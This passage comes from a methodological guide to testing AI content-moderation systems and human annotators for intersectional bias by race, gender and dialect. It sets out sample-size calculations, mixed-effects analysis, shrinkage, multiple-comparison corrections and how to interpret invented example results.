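| Race × gender, SAE posts | (8 − 6) − (7 − 5) | 0 | The gender gap is the same for Black and white authors |
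| Three-way | 3 − 0 | 3 | Race and gender combine differently in the two dialects |
| Dialect × gender | (13 − 9.5) − (7.5 − 5.5) | 1.5 | AAE raises the flag rate more under men's names |
| Dialect × race | (12.5 − 10) − (7 − 6) | 1.5 | AAE raises the flag rate more under Black authors' names |

An experiment that used only SAE would have found no interaction between race and gender here. Averaging over both dialects would have given an interaction of 1.5 points, half its size in the other dialect.

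Results on the hateful messages help explain these numbers. Suppose the model flags more of the harmless posts attributed to Black men. If it also catches more of the hate speech attributed to them, it might simply be applying a lower threshold to them. If it catches less, it is less accurate for them on both kinds of post.

### How many messages the test needs

For independent posts, the number needed in each cell (one combination of traits) is approximately

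n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × k × p(1 − p) / d²,

where k is the number of cells in the contrast, p is the flag rate and d is the size of the contrast to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the contrast if it exists. Each cell adds p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the contrast, which is why n grows with k.

With a flag rate of 10% and a contrast of 3 percentage points, detecting a two-way interaction requires about 3,140 posts in each of four cells (7.85 × 4 × 0.09 / 0.0009). A three-way contrast of the same size requires about 6,300 in each of eight cells. A main effect of 3 points requires only about 785 in each of four cells, because each side of the comparison averages two cells, which cuts the variance to a quarter of the two-way interaction's.

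The effects of names may be small, and halving the difference an experiment must detect quadruples the sample it needs. In Törnberg's names experiment, 18 of 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was only 1.2 points. Detecting a two-way interaction of that size would take about 19,600 posts per cell.

Using the same message in every version reduces these numbers. A model that flags one version of a message will probably flag most of the others, and subtracting one version's label from another's removes that shared tendency. If the labels of any two versions have a correlation of r, the required number of messages is the number needed for independent samples multiplied by (1 − r).

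| Contrast of 3 points in the eight-cell design | Independent posts per cell | Messages if r = 0.5 | Messages if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of race or gender | 392 | 196 | 78 |
| Two-way, averaged over the third trait | 1,570 | 785 | 314 |
| Three-way | 6,280 | 3,140 | 1,256 |

(The first two rows have half as many posts per cell as the four-cell figures because the posts are spread over twice as many cells.)

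For every interaction in the table, the relevant correlation is between versions in the same dialect. It should be high because those versions have identical wording. The main effect of dialect gains less from correlation because it compares different wordings.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* has 260 pairs, which at a correlation of 0.8 are enough to reliably detect only three-way contrasts of about 6.6 points or more. An experiment with 3,140 harmless messages and 3,140 hateful ones, each in 12 versions, would require about 75,000 prompts per model.

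Asking a model about the same message 50 times averages out randomness in its answers, but it can't show how the model would treat other messages. Suppose the true contrast varies between messages with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 messages, the margin of error would stay at about ±9 points however often researchers repeated the prompts. With 1,000 messages, each tested once, variation between messages would contribute only about ±1.2 points. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, treating repeated answers as independent makes the standard error too small. Treating paraphrases as independent has the same effect, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when it estimates uncertainty. In this experiment, researchers would resample each message together with all 12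 of its versions.

### Analysing the results on both scales

A suitable model for the eight main groups is

log odds of a flag = message effect + name effect + dialect + race + gender + three two-way interactions + one three-way interaction.

The message effect gives each message its own baseline. The name effect keeps one unusual name from being mistaken for a difference between groups. The effect of dialect should also vary by message, because some translations will be better than others. In Haq and Saldías's study of refusals, the prompt effect had an estimated variance of 100.4 on the log-odds scale. A logistic model assumes a random variance of only about 3.3 for each answer, so the differences between prompts were far larger.

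The interaction terms in this model are based on odds, so researchers should use the fitted model to predict all eight flag rates, then report the contrasts in percentage points and as ratios, with an interval for each. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) recommends almost always reporting interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales. It cites a review of 75 epidemiological studies, of which 61% assessed an interaction or a difference in effects between groups, but only one reported an additive measure.

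Their lung cancer example shows how much the choice of scale can matter. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The interaction is positive on the additive scale, at +2.99 percentage points, but negative on the multiplicative scale, where the ratio is 0.78 (below 1). They also describe a shortcut that estimates the direction of an additive interaction from odds ratios. It relies on the outcome being rare in every group, often taken to mean below 10%, so it would be unsafe for the hateful messages, because a good system should flag most of them.

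### Small groups and multiple comparisons

The eight main cells are equally large by design, but small groups become a problem again if researchers add ages, more racial groups or non-binary authors, or divide the results by topic. James Foulds and colleagues warn in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) that estimates for small intersectional groups are unreliable, and they propose Bayesian models for such groups.

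Multilevel models offer a related solution, which Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, explain for health data. The model moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further if the group is small. This is called shrinkage. In the simplest version,

adjusted rate = R × observed rate + (1 − R) × average rate,

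where R = (variance between groups) / (variance between groups + variance within a group / number of posts).

Suppose the average flag rate is 10%, the true group rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and one group has an observed rate of 16%. With 100 posts in that group, R is 9 / (9 + 900/100) = 0.5, and the adjusted rate is 13%. With 1,000 posts, R is 0.91 and the adjusted rate is 15.5%.

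When the model includes the separate effects of race, gender and dialect, it shrinks each group's estimated rate towards the rate those effects predict. The remaining difference is the group's estimated interaction. Shrinkage protects against false alarms but can hide real harm to a very small group, so researchers should publish the raw rates too. Shrinkage is of little use for the eight main cells, because eight groups are too few to estimate the variance between groups well. For groups with very few flags, the usual normal approximation may also fail. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) develops tests that adapt to group size.

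In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), Foulds and colleagues compare the probability of an outcome across every pair of intersectional groups, which can show the largest gap but not whether race, gender and dialect interact. In the invented table above, Black men writing in AAE have three times the flag rate of white women writing in SAE. A platform should know this, but a ratio that large could arise without any interaction.

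Testing many models and contrasts raises the chance of false positives. Four interaction contrasts on five models make 20 tests. If the tests were independent and no interaction existed, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be 64%. Researchers should name a few main tests in advance and correct them with Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. With 20 tests, detecting a 3-point two-way interaction at the first step would take about 5,970 independent posts per cell, compared with 3,140 without correction.

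For a wider search, the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. Törnberg applied it to 2,964 tests of names and found 116 significant effects, about six of which might be false at the usual 5% limit. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, separates results that remain significant after a strict correction from exploratory results that don't. The same separation would suit this experiment.

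### A parallel arm with human annotators

Each annotator should see only one version of a message, chosen at random, because people who saw the same message under several names would quickly guess the purpose of the study. For example, each person could judge 24 harmless posts, three from each of the eight cells, mixed with some hateful and anonymous ones.

If people flagged 10% of the harmless posts, detecting a 3-point two-way interaction would take about 12,560 judgments from 523 people, and a three-way contrast about 50,200 judgments from 2,100 people. If they flagged 30%, the tests would need about 1,220 and 4,880 people. Davidson recruited 1,854, so the two-way test is realistic, though the three-way test would be expensive. These figures treat judgments as independent, but some people react to the stated identity more than others, so the analysis would need effects for each annotator.

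Researchers should recruit both annotators who speak AAE and annotators who are unfamiliar with it. If only the unfamiliar annotators flagged more AAE posts, and the author's name made no difference, misunderstanding would be a likely cause. Testing whether the race-by-gender contrast differs between the two groups would again need about 50,200 judgments.

Annotators may still notice that the names vary and adjust their answers. Comparing each person's first few judgments with their later ones would give some indication of this. Researchers also need to set a rule beforehand for excluding careless answers. Davidson excluded choices made within one second or after more than two minutes.

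### Results that would count for and against intersectional bias

Two checks should come before the main results. Researchers could randomly split the white men's names into two halves and compare them as if they were different groups, which should show no difference beyond chance. They could also add an obvious attack to some harmless messages and confirm that the flag rate rises.

Researchers also need to decide in advance how large an interaction can be and still count as negligible. If the limit is 3 percentage points, the whole 90% interval for the contrast must lie between −3 and +3 to show that the interaction is negligible. If there is no true interaction and the flag rate is 10%, they would need about 3,430 independent posts per cell for an 80% chance of meeting this standard, slightly more than they would need to detect a 3-point interaction.

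| Result for harmless posts | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The race × gender contrast differs from zero after correction, and does so again with new messages and names | Evidence for intersectional bias in how the system or annotators treat stated authors |
| The dialect × gender contrast differs from zero in the same way | Evidence that the penalty for AAE depends on the author's perceived gender |
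| The three-way contrast differs from zero in the same way | Evidence that race and gender combine differently in AAE and SAE |
| The whole interval lies within the limits set in advance | Evidence against an interaction large enough to matter for such posts |
| The contrast disappears when researchers change the names or remove a few messages | Evidence against a general effect of race and gender |
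| The interval includes both zero and large effects | Inconclusive |
| Black men have the highest flag rate, but the contrasts are close to zero | Separate effects that add up, which may be unfair without being an interaction |
| Only Black men differ significantly from anonymous authors | Inconclusive until researchers test the contrast itself |

Researchers can easily mistake an inconclusive result for evidence against bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with job-seeker personas of a stated race and gender. When the job postings contained exclusionary language, scores averaged 6.80 for Black women and 6.78 for Black men, and the test for an interaction between race and gender gave a p-value of 0.21. The paper takes this to suggest that gender neither amplifies nor weakens the effect of race. That may be true, but supporting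 it would require a confidence interval for the interaction narrow enough to rule out effects that matter.

Even a convincing null result would apply only to the average contrast on the chosen scale. Evans and colleagues note that the absence of a statistical interaction neither proves nor disproves that people have intersectional experiences. For example, Black women might have posts removed because they discuss misogynoir in ways no other group would, and an experiment that attributes the same messages to every author can't measure that.
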